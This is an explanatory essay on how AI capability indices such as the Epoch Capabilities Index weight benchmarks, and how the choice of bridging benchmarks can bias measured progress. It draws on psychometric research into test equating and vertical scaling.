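Real benchmarks differ in slope and noise, so they have unequal influence even if each ability has the same number of them. The formulas Epoch AI publishes for its index make it possible to estimate by how much. A benchmark helps to determine a model's place if its score rises quickly with capability and has little noise. The score rises at a rate of αμ(1 − μ), where α is the slope and μ the expected score. The noise has a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's typical error at an expected score of 50%. Squaring both and dividing the first by the second gives

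influence ≈ α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

A model's capability in the index is roughly an average of the values that its benchmarks would give separately, weighted by their influence.

ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. If the two are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts (0.21/0.08)² ≈ 6.9 times as much toward the capability estimate for a model in the middle of both ranges. Suppose a model scores 60% on ARC-AGI, which alone would place it at 147.3, and 46% on WeirdML, which alone would place it at 143.4. Together, the scores place it at about 146.8, only 0.5 below the ARC-AGI value. The two benchmarks would have equal influence if ARC-AGI were 2.6 times as noisy as WeirdML, for example if the noise were 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 3.8 on WeirdML.

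The slopes show only how quickly scores rise with capability, so they don't imply that abstract puzzles are seven times as important as unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI estimates slopes and noise from the same scores it uses to estimate everything else, which probably tilts the scale further toward abilities that many benchmarks test. If a benchmark tests a partly separate ability, its scores won't fit the pattern of the others, and a one-ability formula can account for the mismatch only as noise. The fit will then tend to assign that benchmark a larger σ_b, and doubling σ_b cuts its influence to a quarter. An ability can therefore lose weight both because few benchmarks test it and because each of those benchmarks counts for less.

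### The mixture changes along the scale

A benchmark's influence also depends on how well the model does on it. The term μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 at an expected score of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so a benchmark counts about a third as much for a model that scores 90% on it as for one that scores 50%. The formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where it somewhat exaggerates the decline. Still, as models saturate one benchmark, most of its influence shifts to harder ones.

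This changes what the index measures if harder benchmarks test different abilities. For example, an older knowledge test might have a difficulty of 135 and a newer agentic test a difficulty of 155, both with a slope of 0.1 and the same noise.

| Model's capability | Expected score, knowledge test | Expected score, agentic test | Share of influence, knowledge test | Share of influence, agentic test |
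|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 50% | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| 145 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 155 | 88% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

A gain from 135 to 140 mostly reflects more knowledge, while a gain from 150 to 155 mostly reflects more agentic skill. This kind of change in the mix of abilities being measured, whether along a scale or over time, is called a *construct shift*.

Liao and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 children's answers to 20 questions from a reading test for American kindergarteners and first graders. They found two factors, with a correlation of 0.62. The easiest questions, which asked children to name letters, depended only on one factor, while the hardest, which asked them to decode words or fill in blanks, depended only on the other. Across the questions, difficulty had a correlation of 0.92 with which factor the question tested. A one-ability scale fitted to this test mostly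 measures knowledge of letters at the low end and decoding at the high end, even though all the children's scores are on the same scale.

Psychometricians disagree about whether it is a fault for a scale to measure different skills at different levels. Liao and colleagues quote James Carlson, who argued in 2017 that such a scale can reasonably describe growth in a school subject, because teachers emphasise different things in each grade. Other researchers consider the scores distorted, because the same number of points represents different skills at different levels. For AI, Carlson's view suits a broad chart of progress in whatever testers found challenging at the time. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether models improved faster from 130 to 150 than from 150 to 170, because the two gains may be in different skills.

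### A summary of scores and not their cause

One number can fit benchmark scores well even when several abilities produced them. Reckase points out that questions can each require several skills and still yield one-dimensional data if they all require the same combination. If every benchmark in a set required coding and knowledge in equal parts, a one-ability formula would fit the scores as well as if the benchmarks measured a single ability.

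How well an index represents an ability depends on which models are compared. In the previous section's example, coding and knowledge had a correlation of 0.2 among models released in the same month, but 0.8 when several years were pooled, because general progress had raised both. An index fitted to the pooled models, with three coding benchmarks and one for knowledge, has a correlation of 0.88 with knowledge. The trend over time raises this correlation, but it doesn't help distinguish models released in the same month. Among those models, the same index has a correlation of 0.96 with coding but only 0.45 with knowledge.

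The index therefore measures how well a model does on this set of benchmarks relative to this population of models. It can also be used to predict results on new benchmarks that need a similar mix of abilities. It doesn't show that a model has an internal quantity called capability, or that training that raised a model's index would raise all its scores.

### Is general capability "deep" or "contingent"?

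Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Customers want models that do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities and the scores rise together.

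Benchmark scores look roughly the same whether models have one underlying ability or separate abilities that rise together with developers' budgets. In the earlier example of pooled models, coding and knowledge would have a correlation of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 even if they were unrelated among models of the same age. This correlation is enough to produce a large general factor, even though only the budgets connect the two abilities.

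The history of AI has examples that favour each reading. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict largely unfiltered text from the web, and they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Burnham saw the borderline "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to pay for each ability separately if improving one improved all the others. But training on such data might still transfer widely to other tasks, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

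Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task, using a benchmark that could not have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is hard to do well. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different kinds of task and see how much each copy improves at the others. Hardy and colleagues found that model size and instruction tuning are associated with different factors, which suggests that not every improvement is general. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment would provide, because it comes from comparing existing models.

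In a deep world, a high index score is a reason to expect good performance in a field that no benchmark covers, but in a contingent world it is a reason only if the developer has worked on that field or something close to it. Burnham thinks there is some transfer between tasks, but that progress in a mostly contingent world would stay broad only as long as developers could keep paying for it.

### Does capability have a unit?

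Even if a single ability explained all the scores, it might not have a natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is more capable but not by how much. Unlike a rise of one degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature, a rise of five index points may not be the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 170.

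The intervals in the Epoch Capabilities Index come from its assumed S-curve, which treats raising the expected benchmark score from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73%, and from 73% to 88% as equal gains in capability. If the expected score instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the last gain would be about two-thirds as large as each of the others. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues fitted both shapes to the benchmark data, and that the two fits explained almost the same share of the variation (86.4% and 86.8%). The data therefore can't show which set of intervals is right.

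Lewis considers this a minor problem by itself. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a different curve would change individual gaps but not the overall picture. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks should all relate to capability in the same way. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

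An analyst could avoid part of this problem by using only benchmarks with equal slopes. A given gain in capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, which is a meaningful unit. But as Lewis points out, this unit measures success at answering benchmark questions, and how that relates to what people mean by capability is still unknown.

The Epoch index rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons rise exponentially. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, because the index is close to linear in the logarithm of the time horizon. Reading time horizons directly as amounts of capability leads to the odd conclusion that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. In the 2025 version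 of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis attributes the sizes of such steps mostly to the modelling assumptions.

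Readers who commented on Lewis's essay mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about how much it matters. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with it. Another replied that even temperature is less simple than it looks. Thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and differ elsewhere, and equal steps in kelvins aren't equally difficult for someone cooling a quantum computer. This commenter thought engineers manage by choosing the outcomes they care about, building a model that predicts them from what they can measure, and checking it continually. This approach favours narrow questions, such as how likely an AI system is to complete a week-long task, over questions about general capability. A third commenter was confident that the Epoch index and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so steady progress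 on one is the same as exponential progress on the other. Lewis largely agrees, but this doesn't show which of the two axes, if either, is proportional to capability.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary, because money matters to people directly. But a trend in a meaningful unit isn't necessarily safe to extrapolate. A commenter who agreed that revenue is "a pretty nice number" noted that extending its trend would have Anthropic earning as much as the rest of the world economy within about three years.

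The engineers' approach gives index points a practical meaning without assuming a natural unit. The rule of thumb from the index's launch was that five points go with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, and researchers can check this against the measured time horizons of newer models. If it still holds, the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 predicts that one has about twice the time horizon of the other. The gap doesn't show that the improvement is equal to any other five-point gain, particularly if the benchmarks that separate models at 170 test different abilities from those that separated models at 130.

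## How does the choice of bridging benchmarks tilt the scale?

The distance between two generations of models on the scale depends on the abilities tested by the few bridging benchmarks that connect them.

Suppose only two abilities matter, knowledge and coding, and new models exceed old ones by 1 unit in knowledge and 3 in coding. Every benchmark has a slope of 1. (On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of these units would be ten index points.) Only one benchmark has been run on both generations, and old models score 50% on it.

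If this bridge tests only knowledge, new models are 1 unit ahead on it, and the S-curve gives them an expected score of σ(1), or 73%. On a bridge that draws equally on both abilities they are (1 + 3)/2 = 2 units ahead and score 88%. On a pure coding bridge they are 3 units ahead and score 95%. An analyst who sees only the scores turns them back into gaps with ln(score / (1 − score)):

| What the bridge tests | Old models' score | New models' score | Gap between the generations |
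|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50% | 73% | 1 |
| Both equally | 50% | 88% | 2 |
| Coding | 50% | 95% | 3 |

The models are identical in all three rows, and the one-ability formula fits the scores perfectly in each. School tests have a similar problem. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) found that, on mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7, pupils seemed to improve much more from one grade to the next when the shared questions came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one. A mixture of questions from both grades gave results in between.

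Changing the bridge shifts all the new models by the same amount, because the other benchmarks they were tested on only determine their positions relative to each other, not relative to old models. Replacing the knowledge bridge with the coding bridge therefore raises every new model by 2 units without changing the ranking within either generation. This wouldn't affect a choice between two models released this autumn, but it would triple the progress shown on a chart.

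### The general formula

With any number of abilities, the gap that an analyst finds through a bridge is

gap = λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the true difference between the two generations in one ability, and each λ is the bridge's loading on that ability. The loadings add up to 1 here because all slopes are 1. Otherwise, the analyst divides the sum by the slope that the one-ability formula uses for the bridge. In *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, Dorans, Lin and colleagues (2014) derive a similar sum for school tests by adding up how much each question depends on each ability.

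Whether a gap of 1 or 3 is wrong depends on what the scale's makers want it to measure. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes two definitions of growth for tests that follow children through school. One counts growth on the material taught in particular grades, and the other counts growth on everything in the subject. If schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, pupils will improve more on division questions in those grades than in grades 5 and 6. Both figures are correct for division but may misrepresent growth in mathematics as a whole.

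An index of general capability needs a similar decision about how much each ability should count. If the intended weights are equal, the right gap in the example is 2. With two abilities, the linking bias is

bias = (bridge's loading on coding − intended weight on coding) × (coding gap − knowledge gap)

For the coding bridge, this is (1 − 0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1 unit too much, and for the knowledge bridge it is (0 − 0.5) × (3 − 1) = −1, or 1 unit too little. The reference composite could serve as the intended weights, but the fit produces it automatically, and nobody chose it for its meaning.

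### Two bridges instead of one

A knowledge bridge and a coding bridge together give a somewhat different result from a single mixed one. If an old and a new model both take both bridges, and the slopes stay at 1, the gap that best fits the four scores by least squares is about 1.6 instead of 2. The coding result has less influence on the fit because the new model's 95% on coding lies near the flat end of the S-curve. An ability in which models have improved quickly can therefore lose weight in the link, because new models already score close to the top of the benchmark.

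The Epoch index also estimates the slopes, which makes a disagreement between bridges harder to notice. In the example, the software could give the coding bridge three times the slope of the knowledge bridge. A single gap would then explain both jumps, so comparing the generations would not reveal a second ability. The analyst could find evidence against this result only in the spread of scores within each generation, for example if models of the same age differed no more on the coding bridge than on the knowledge bridge.

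Ho and colleagues describe how splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight, and the same applies to bridges. In the example, splitting the coding bridge into two halves on which every model scores as before would raise the best-fitting gap from 1.6 to about 1.9.

Real indices contain some divisions like this. Epoch AI lists the hardest tier of FrontierMath separately from the three lower tiers, and ARC-AGI-1 separately from ARC-AGI-2. The parts differ in difficulty, so each helps separate models that the other can't. But listing them separately still gives one kind of task two places in the index.

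Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the answers to individual questions where these are available. How test makers group their questions would then no longer matter, but the number of questions would matter more. MMLU has about 16,000, so in a plain question-by-question fit it could far outweigh a benchmark of a few hundred. The analyst would still have to decide how much each ability should count.

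### Lopsided bridging models

The models used to link two benchmarks can also bias the link. Suppose an established knowledge benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a new coding benchmark has a true difficulty of 1, meaning that a model needs a coding ability of 1 to score 50%. Suppose also that the only models that have taken both have a knowledge ability of 0 and a coding ability of 1, so they are 1 unit better at coding than at knowledge.

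These models score 50% on the knowledge benchmark, which puts them at 0 on the scale. They also score 50% on the coding benchmark, so the analyst concludes that its difficulty is 0 too, which is 1 unit too low. Suppose a developer then runs only the coding benchmark on a balanced model with 1 unit of each ability. The model scores 50%, so the index places it at 0, although it belongs at 1 on any mix of the two abilities. Model R lost its lead in the same way in the worked link at the start.

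The error depends on how much the new model's gap between coding and knowledge ability differs from that of the bridging models. If the new model were also 1 unit better at coding than at knowledge, its score on the coding benchmark would place it correctly on the knowledge scale. Errors can also cancel when one bridging model is 1 unit better at coding than at knowledge and another is 1 unit worse, so that their average gives the new benchmark about the right difficulty. Calibrating a benchmark on models from several developers is therefore safer than calibrating it on many models from one.

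Developers do differ in this way. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their index predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software has lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index scores.

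If most early results on a new coding benchmark came from Claude models, the benchmark would probably look easier than it is. The error would be smaller than in the example, because a Claude model's place on the index depends on many benchmarks, some of which also test coding. The error would most affect a model with only a few scores, mainly on the new benchmark.

### A false acceleration

Steady progress can look like an acceleration if the tilt changes over the years. A constant tilt changes how fast models seem to improve, but it can't by itself create an apparent acceleration. Suppose that knowledge grows by 1 unit and coding by 3 units every year. At first, the benchmarks that link one year's models to the next have a weight of 0.75 on knowledge and 0.25 on coding, so the index rises by 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 a year. Testers then replace these benchmarks, the weight on coding goes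 up to 0.75, and the index rises by 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 a year.

| Year | Weight on coding | Gain in the year | Index at the end of the year | Index if the weight had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |

Progress appears to speed up by two-thirds, although neither ability has sped up. Both versions of the index reach 10 after five years, so checking the total gain would not reveal the problem. Extrapolating from the last two years would give 2.5 units a year, while the version with fixed weights gives 2. A shift toward an ability that improves slowly would also produce a false slowdown.

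A construct shift affects a trend because the yearly gain is a weighted sum of the gains in each ability. The yearly gain changes if either those gains or their weights change, and the index doesn't separate the two. Moses quotes others who have called such scales in schools a "folding ruler" and a "ruler that bends".

The weights shift as test-takers improve. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) note that almost all pupils master low-level skills as they move to higher grades, so those skills no longer separate pupils. Saturated benchmarks drop out of AI comparisons in the same way, and their replacements often test something else. The 13 benchmarks from before 2022 in Ho and colleagues' list, such as HellaSwag, TriviaQA and GSM8K, test common sense, knowledge, language, mathematics and abstract puzzles. None of them tests coding or agentic work, but more than half of the 19 released from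 August 2024 on do.

Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in their own index, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, with the break in April 2024. A construct shift could account for part of it, but probably not all. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, also began to grow faster in 2024, whereas in the example above a measure of coding alone would have risen at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues also tested how often their method finds an acceleration in artificial data that contains none. Those data had only one ability, so the test covers false alarms caused by noise but not those caused by a change in the mix.

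### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Collecting more results reduces random error but does not correct an error caused by the choice of bridge. Suppose that each pair of an old and a new model gives the gap between the generations with a random error of 0.5 units. The average of 25 pairs then has a random error of 0.1. If every pair were linked through the knowledge bridge, the analyst would report a gap of 1 with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2, which is far from the intended gap of 2. Adding more pairs, or more knowledge questions to the bridge, would only narrow the interval.

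The usual error estimates don't cover this bias. Moses explains that the standard error of a link normally describes how much the result would vary with a different sample of test takers answering the same questions on the same tests. Epoch AI's Bayesian intervals describe the uncertainty about a model's place on the composite scale, but not how far that scale is from the one its users have in mind.

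Removing outlier questions doesn't solve the problem either. Analysts often plot each shared question's difficulty in one group against its difficulty in the other and discard the questions far from the line. *Vertical Equating and Item Selection* notes that people tend to discard outliers from both sides of the line, so the average difference in difficulty, and therefore the link, hardly changes. And if most of the shared questions test knowledge, the outliers may be the few coding questions, so deleting them would make the bridge more one-sided.

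Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, to test how much their results depended on particular ones. The typical rate of progress hardly changed. However, the remaining benchmarks have on average the same mix of abilities as the full set, so a tilt in the full set would persist in most of the refits. Leaving out all the coding benchmarks would test for such a tilt more directly.

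In a long chain of links, a consistent bias grows faster than random error. Four links with independent random errors of 0.25 have a combined error of 0.5, because the errors partly cancel. But if each of the four links understates its gap by 1 unit, the total is 4 units too small.

Additional bridges help if they test different abilities. When a knowledge bridge gives a gap of 1 and a coding bridge gives 3, the disagreement is a warning, but the analyst will see it only by calculating the two gaps separately before combining them. Testing organisations use several links partly for this reason. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016 the makers of the SAT, an American admission test, linked each new version to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to detect. Because those versions all followed one plan, comparing the links could reveal a bad one but not a bias that all four shared.

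### When the bias disappears

The formula for the bias multiplies two differences, so the bias is zero if either difference is zero. This happens when all the benchmarks, including the bridge, measure the same mix of abilities, even if that mix contains several. It also happens when models differ along only one direction, so that a model's lead in one ability is always a fixed proportion of its lead in each of the others. In the example, this would mean equal gaps in knowledge and coding. If the gaps were unequal but in a fixed proportion, changing the bridge would stretch or shrink them all by the same factor, and the slopes could absorb the change.

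Dorans and colleagues examined both cases by reanalysing a simulation from 2011. The simulation has pupils in three grades and 80-question tests that cover two areas of a subject. The first test has four questions on area 1 for every question on area 2. It is linked separately in each grade to other tests with the same mix or a different one, using 100,000 simulated pupils each time. Average ability in both areas is 0 in the lowest grade and 0.30 in the highest. In the middle grade, it is 0.15 in area 1 and 0.25 in area 2.

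When both tests had the same mix, the links from the three grades agreed almost perfectly, whether the correlation between the two abilities was 0.50 or 0.95. When the second test reversed the mix, with four questions on area 2 for every question on area 1, the lowest and highest grades still gave nearly the same link, but the middle grade gave a noticeably different one. This is because an average pupil in the middle grade has a weighted sum of 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17 on the first test's mix and 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.23 on the second's. In the highest grade, both sums are 0.30. The second test therefore looks 0.06 units easier in the middle grade than in the others.

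The middle grade stood out even when the abilities had a correlation of 0.95. High correlations between AI benchmarks likewise don't make the choice of bridge unimportant. A correlation among the models of one generation shows that models that are better at coding also tend to have more knowledge, but not that the next generation will improve equally in both. In the running example, even if coding and knowledge were almost perfectly correlated within each generation, the gap would still be 1 through a knowledge bridge and 3 through a coding bridge.

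AI benchmarks don't all measure the same mix of abilities, because the makers of an index choose them to cover different ones. Newer models do lead older ones by roughly similar amounts across abilities, since they are better at nearly everything, but the gaps aren't equal because developers have different priorities. The bias from the choice of bridge shrinks in proportion to the difference between these gaps. If new models were ahead by 1.9 units in knowledge and 2.1 in coding, a bridge that measured only coding would overstate the equally weighted gap of 2.0 by only 0.1.

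### A miniature of the whole test

Exam boards often have to compare two groups of students who took different versions of an exam. They give both groups some common questions, called an *anchor*, which has the same role as a bridging benchmark. Traditionally, the anchor should be a miniature of the whole test, with the same mix of content and a similar average difficulty. Moses adds the long-standing advice that it should have at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test's length. If half of an exam tests coding and half tests knowledge, so does a miniature, and in the running example it gives the right gap of 2.

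Researchers have relaxed parts of this rule. In *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012) looked for the question difficulties that make anchor scores correlate most highly with total scores. The miniature was not the best choice under the models they considered. Moses likewise says that the anchor's spread of difficulty need not match the test's. Using data from several professional credentialing exams, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker concluded in *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints* that strict content proportions may be unnecessary if the exam measures a single ability.

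*Mixed-Format Test Equating* reports that as the abilities behind different question formats became more distinct, it mattered more whether the anchor represented all the formats, especially when the groups differed in ability. Surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the anchor represented all the content areas, even when those were distinct too. The formula allows for this, because an unrepresentative anchor does no harm if the groups differ by the same amount in every content area. Content could still matter when one group is much further ahead in some areas than in others.

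A bridge between generations of AI models can rarely follow the rule that it should be a miniature of the full test, because testers use benchmarks with different content for old and new models. Two versions of an exam follow the same plan, but if a quarter of the old benchmark set tests coding and three quarters of the new set does, no bridge can be a miniature of both. *Research on the Representativeness of the Anchor Items in Test Linking* makes a related distinction for school tests. The idea of a miniature applies to linking parallel versions of a test, and "representative" means something different when the tests are for different grades.

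A bridging benchmark must also suit the ability of both old and new models. With a slope of 1, moving from 5% to 95% takes about 6 units, so a bridge works well only if the generations are less than about 6 units apart in the ability it tests. If new models were 8 units ahead in coding, they would score over 99% on a coding benchmark where old models scored 5%. On a benchmark that suited the new models, the old ones would score near zero. The abilities that have improved most are therefore the hardest to include in a bridge, and the usable benchmarks tend to test abilities that have changed less. This lowers the measured gap between generations, though linking them through models of intermediate ability can avoid some of the problem.

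Bridges in AI are also rarely planned. Most exist because testers still run an old benchmark on new models, or because someone has run a new benchmark on a few old models. The testing conditions often change too. Moses lists the same instructions, timing and scoring among the requirements for interchangeable scores, but Ho and colleagues note that outside leaderboards generally don't use the same *scaffold* (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) for every model. If new models take a bridging benchmark with better tools than old models had, part of the measured gap comes from the tools.

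Schools also use what Moses calls the *scaling test* design, which avoids some of these difficulties. Pupils in all grades take the test for their own grade and a second test that covers the whole subject. The Iowa Test of Basic Skills, the ACT and the SAT have all used this design. An AI version could contain knowledge and coding questions in the intended proportions, from very easy to very hard, and testers could run it on every model that is still available. They could retest a model from 2023 in its original form, whereas a pupil from 2023 will have changed since then.

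Such a test would be expensive, since most of its questions would be too easy or too hard for any one model. It would also need easy versions of tasks that old models can't do. The easy version of a week-long software project might be a ten-line function, and a model can be good at writing short functions without being able to plan a project.

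## How large has this bias been in school and admission tests?

When two versions of an exam follow the same plan, linking them as if they measured one ability usually changes scores very little, even if they measure two abilities. The errors grow when the tests or their shared questions differ in content, and can be large on scales used to track pupils across several grades.

### Does the link change from group to group?

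An exam board that issues several versions of an exam wants their scores to be interchangeable. Psychometricians call a link that achieves this an *equating*. An equating should be the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to derive it, a property called *population invariance*. For example, if version B is two points harder than version A for men, it should also be two points harder for women.

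Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two ways to measure how far a link falls short of this. The analyst derives the link separately in each subgroup and compares the results with the link for everyone together. At a score of x on the first test, the root-mean-square difference is

RMSD(x) = √( Σ wⱼ [Lⱼ(x) − L(x)]² ) / σ

Lⱼ(x) is the score on the second test that is equivalent to x in subgroup j, and L(x) is the equivalent score for all test takers together. wⱼ is the subgroup's share of the test takers, and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the second test. The other measure averages the squared differences over all test takers before taking the root, so it gives one number for the whole link. Both measures are zero if every subgroup yields the same link.

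In a simulation that Dorans and colleagues reanalysed, two 80-question tests weighted two areas of a subject in opposite ways, and the link between them in the middle grade differed by 0.06 units of ability from the link in the other two grades. Making every question 0.30 units harder lowers pupils' scores by a little over four points, so 0.06 units corresponds to about 0.8 of a point.

If the three grades are the same size, the overall link differs from the links for the lowest and highest grades by about 0.27 points and from the link for the middle grade by 0.53 points. The root mean square of these differences is 0.38 points, or about 0.03 standard deviations, because scores on such a test have a standard deviation of around 14 points. Testers often ignore differences of less than half the smallest step in reported scores, which here would be half a point. By that standard the link is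 acceptable on average, though the middle grade is just over the limit.

A link can pass this check and still be unfair to individuals. The lowest and highest grades gave nearly the same link because each grade was equally strong in both areas. Based on the difficulties of the simulated questions, a pupil who is one unit above the lowest grade's average in area 1 and at its average in area 2 should score about 52 out of 80 on the first test and 43 on the second. A pupil with the opposite strengths should score about 43 and then 52. The link treats the two tests as equally hard, so it leaves these scores uncorrected.

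Bolt (1999), in *Evaluating the effects of multidimensionality on IRT true-score equating*, considers this loss of *equity* a primary concern when a test measures several abilities. Equity means that test takers have no reason to prefer one version of the test to another. Dorans and colleagues treat population invariance, meaning that the link is the same in every subgroup, as necessary for equating but not sufficient. They point out that even two tests of unrelated abilities can meet this condition if the subgroups differ equally in both. When two tests follow different plans and the link varies between groups, they call the link a *concordance*, which holds only for the group it came from.

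The result also depends on which subgroups the analyst compares. Kim and Walker (2012), listed in NCME's bibliography of testing research, *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), studied people who retook a licensing exam. The link between exam versions seemed to hold for repeaters as a whole, but not when the researchers grouped them by the version they had taken before. Some repeaters may already have seen the questions that link the new version to an old one.

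### Tests that follow one plan

Researchers have checked since the 1980s whether a second ability distorts the equating of admission tests. *The Effects of Violations of Unidimensionality* (Dorans and Kingston, 1985) studied the verbal part of the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between the Assumption of Unidimensionality and the Quality of IRT True-Score Equating* (Cook and colleagues, 1985) compared the verbal part of the SAT with a mathematics test and found that the mathematics test came closer to measuring one ability. It also examined three versions of each test. For each test, one version differed more in structure from the other two than those two differed from each other, so even versions built to the same plan don't match perfectly.

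Camilli, Wang and Fesq (1992) checked the consequences more directly on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In *The Effects of Dimensionality on True Score Conversion Tables*, they applied factor analysis to six versions of the test and found two factors in each, which appeared to be inductive and deductive reasoning. They then estimated the properties of the questions both by fitting all the questions on a version together, as if they measured a single ability, and by fitting the two groups of questions separately and combining the estimates. The two methods produced highly similar tables for converting scores.

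*Assessing the Effect of Multidimensionality on IRT True-Score Equating* (1995) compares links for subgroups on the same exam. Two abilities were enough to explain Black and white test takers' answers. One was analytical reasoning, and the other combined logical reasoning with reading comprehension. Hispanic test takers' answers required a more complex model. Even so, separate score conversions for the three groups appeared equivalent, so using one conversion for everybody did not disadvantage minority candidates.

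Each version of the LSAT contains roughly the same mix of questions. These results are good evidence that a one-ability scale can work for tests with such similar content, even when they measure two abilities. They are much weaker evidence about linking a knowledge benchmark to a coding benchmark, because the LSAT studies did not link tests with different content.

The abilities in these tests can also be very closely related. In a 1991 study of an American computer science exam, Bennett, Rock and Wang treated multiple-choice and written answers as separate factors and found a correlation close to 1 between them. Yi Cao describes this study in *Mixed-Format Test Equating*, then simulates weaker relationships, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.75 between content areas. Cao fitted a one-ability formula to all the results at once, as Epoch AI does for its index. The links became significantly less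 accurate as the abilities became more distinct, but a difference in ability between the two groups of test takers had the largest effect.

Beguin, Hanson and Glas (2000) also simulated tests of several abilities in *Effect of Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent estimation in IRT Equating*. Cao reports that a formula with the right abilities generally produced less error than a one-ability formula. Among one-ability methods, fitting all the tests at once was at least as accurate as fitting each test separately and then joining the scales. In *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent Estimation*, Beguin and Hanson (2001) studied tasks on which strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, and concluded that the amount of bias depends on how the abilities combine. There is therefore no single correlation between abilities at which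 a one-ability scale becomes unsafe.

### What the shared questions cover

In the studies above, the tests had similar content. Other researchers kept the tests fixed and varied the anchor questions that both groups answer. Cao reviews much of this work. In 1985, Klein and Jarjoura compared short anchors that represented the exam's content with longer ones that did not. The longer anchors gave less accurate links, even though a longer anchor has less random error and should normally be better.

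Later results are mixed. Cook and Petersen (1987) found that an anchor that covered the exam's content poorly caused serious problems, especially when the groups differed considerably in ability. Gao, Hanson and Harris (1999) found that a content mismatch alone made little difference but could add to the error when the anchor's difficulty also didn't match the exam's. Hanick and Huang (2002) found almost no effect of content. An earlier study by Petersen, Marco and Stewart (1982) had found that a mismatch in difficulty did more harm than a moderate mismatch in content.

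An unrepresentative anchor causes bias only when the groups differ more in some areas than in others, which helps reconcile these findings. A study that changes the anchor but uses groups that differ by a similar amount in every area will therefore find little bias, even if the anchor is very unrepresentative.

Studies of question formats show larger effects. Tate (2000) simulated exams with both multiple-choice and written questions, where some anchors had only multiple-choice questions. Those anchors worked well when both formats measured the same ability, but produced serious errors when the formats measured moderately correlated abilities. In that case, anchors with both formats in suitable proportions were more reliable.

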